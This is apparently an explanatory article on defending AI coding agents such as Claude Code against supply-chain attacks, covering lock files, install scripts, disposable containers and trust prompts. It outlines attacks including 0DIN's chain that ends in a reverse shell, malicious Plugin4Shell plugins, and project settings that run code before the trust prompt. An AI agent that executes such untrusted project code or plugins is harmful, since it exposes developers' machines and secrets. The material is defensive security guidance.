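A lock file can protect a project from attacks like the one on Axios, a JavaScript library with about 100 million downloads a week. The attackers published a malicious package and, minutes later, two versions of Axios that required it. The only change to Axios was one added line in its `package.json`, according to tl;dr sec. A project whose lock file named an earlier version would have kept installing that version, while a project without a lock file could have received a malicious one automatically. Some package managers can also refuse releases less than a few days old, which gives people time to discover such an attack.

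But a lock file comes from the project's author, so in a stranger's repository it can pin a malicious package. It also doesn't cover text that a package fetches after installation, so it couldn't have stopped 0DIN's chain.

### Install scripts

Many packages run a script of their own during installation, often to compile part of the software for the user's machine. Attackers like these scripts because they run before anyone has used the package. npm can skip them:

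```
npm ci --ignore-scripts
```

Packages that need their scripts may not work afterwards, so a team has to identify the ones it depends on and allow them individually. Python has a partial equivalent in pip's `--only-binary :all:` option, which makes pip accept only prebuilt packages, so it doesn't run their build code on the user's machine.

This defense covers only installation. In 0DIN's chain, the harmful step came later, when Claude Code ran the initialization command. Plugin4Shell didn't need an install script either, because the agent loads the plugin's code. `npm test` still runs the project's test script when install scripts are off, since the user has asked for that script by name.

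### Disposable environments

A team can assume that some of the code will be malicious and run it in a disposable environment, where it can do little harm. This environment is a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project but no passwords or keys. The agent installs the dependencies and runs the tests there, and the developer deletes the environment afterwards.

In 0DIN's demonstration, the reverse shell would have opened inside the container. The attacker could have read and changed the container's copy of the project and used any network access the container had, but wouldn't have found the developer's browser sessions or SSH keys. Egress control could also have blocked the attacker's connection. To block the earlier retrieval too, it would have had to cover DNS lookups, which a filter for web requests may not check.

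Defending against Plugin4Shell requires running the whole agent inside the container. An agent installs plugins for its own use, so a container that runs only the project's tests does not limit a malicious plugin.

### Asking before trusting a new repository

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. They can then stop before the project's settings take effect, but only if nothing from the project runs before they answer. A 2025 flaw allowed project code to run before that point. Claude Code checked the installed version of the package manager Yarn, and Yarn's settings in the project folder could run code during that check, according to GitLab. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

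An automated job often runs with nobody there to answer the question. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reports that Anthropic's GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code on proposed changes to a project, loaded settings from the contributor's version of the files and automatically enabled any tool servers those settings listed. If a user with sufficient privileges triggered the action, a stranger's proposed change could run code on the machine reviewing it. An automated job can avoid this by loading its settings from a branch that only the project's maintainers can change.

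A trust prompt would probably not have stopped 0DIN's attack, because the developer had just asked Claude Code to set up the project and had no obvious reason to refuse. Users often have to answer these prompts without having read the files. The prompt would be more useful if it let them have the agent open the project in a disposable environment until someone had reviewed its build files and dependencies.
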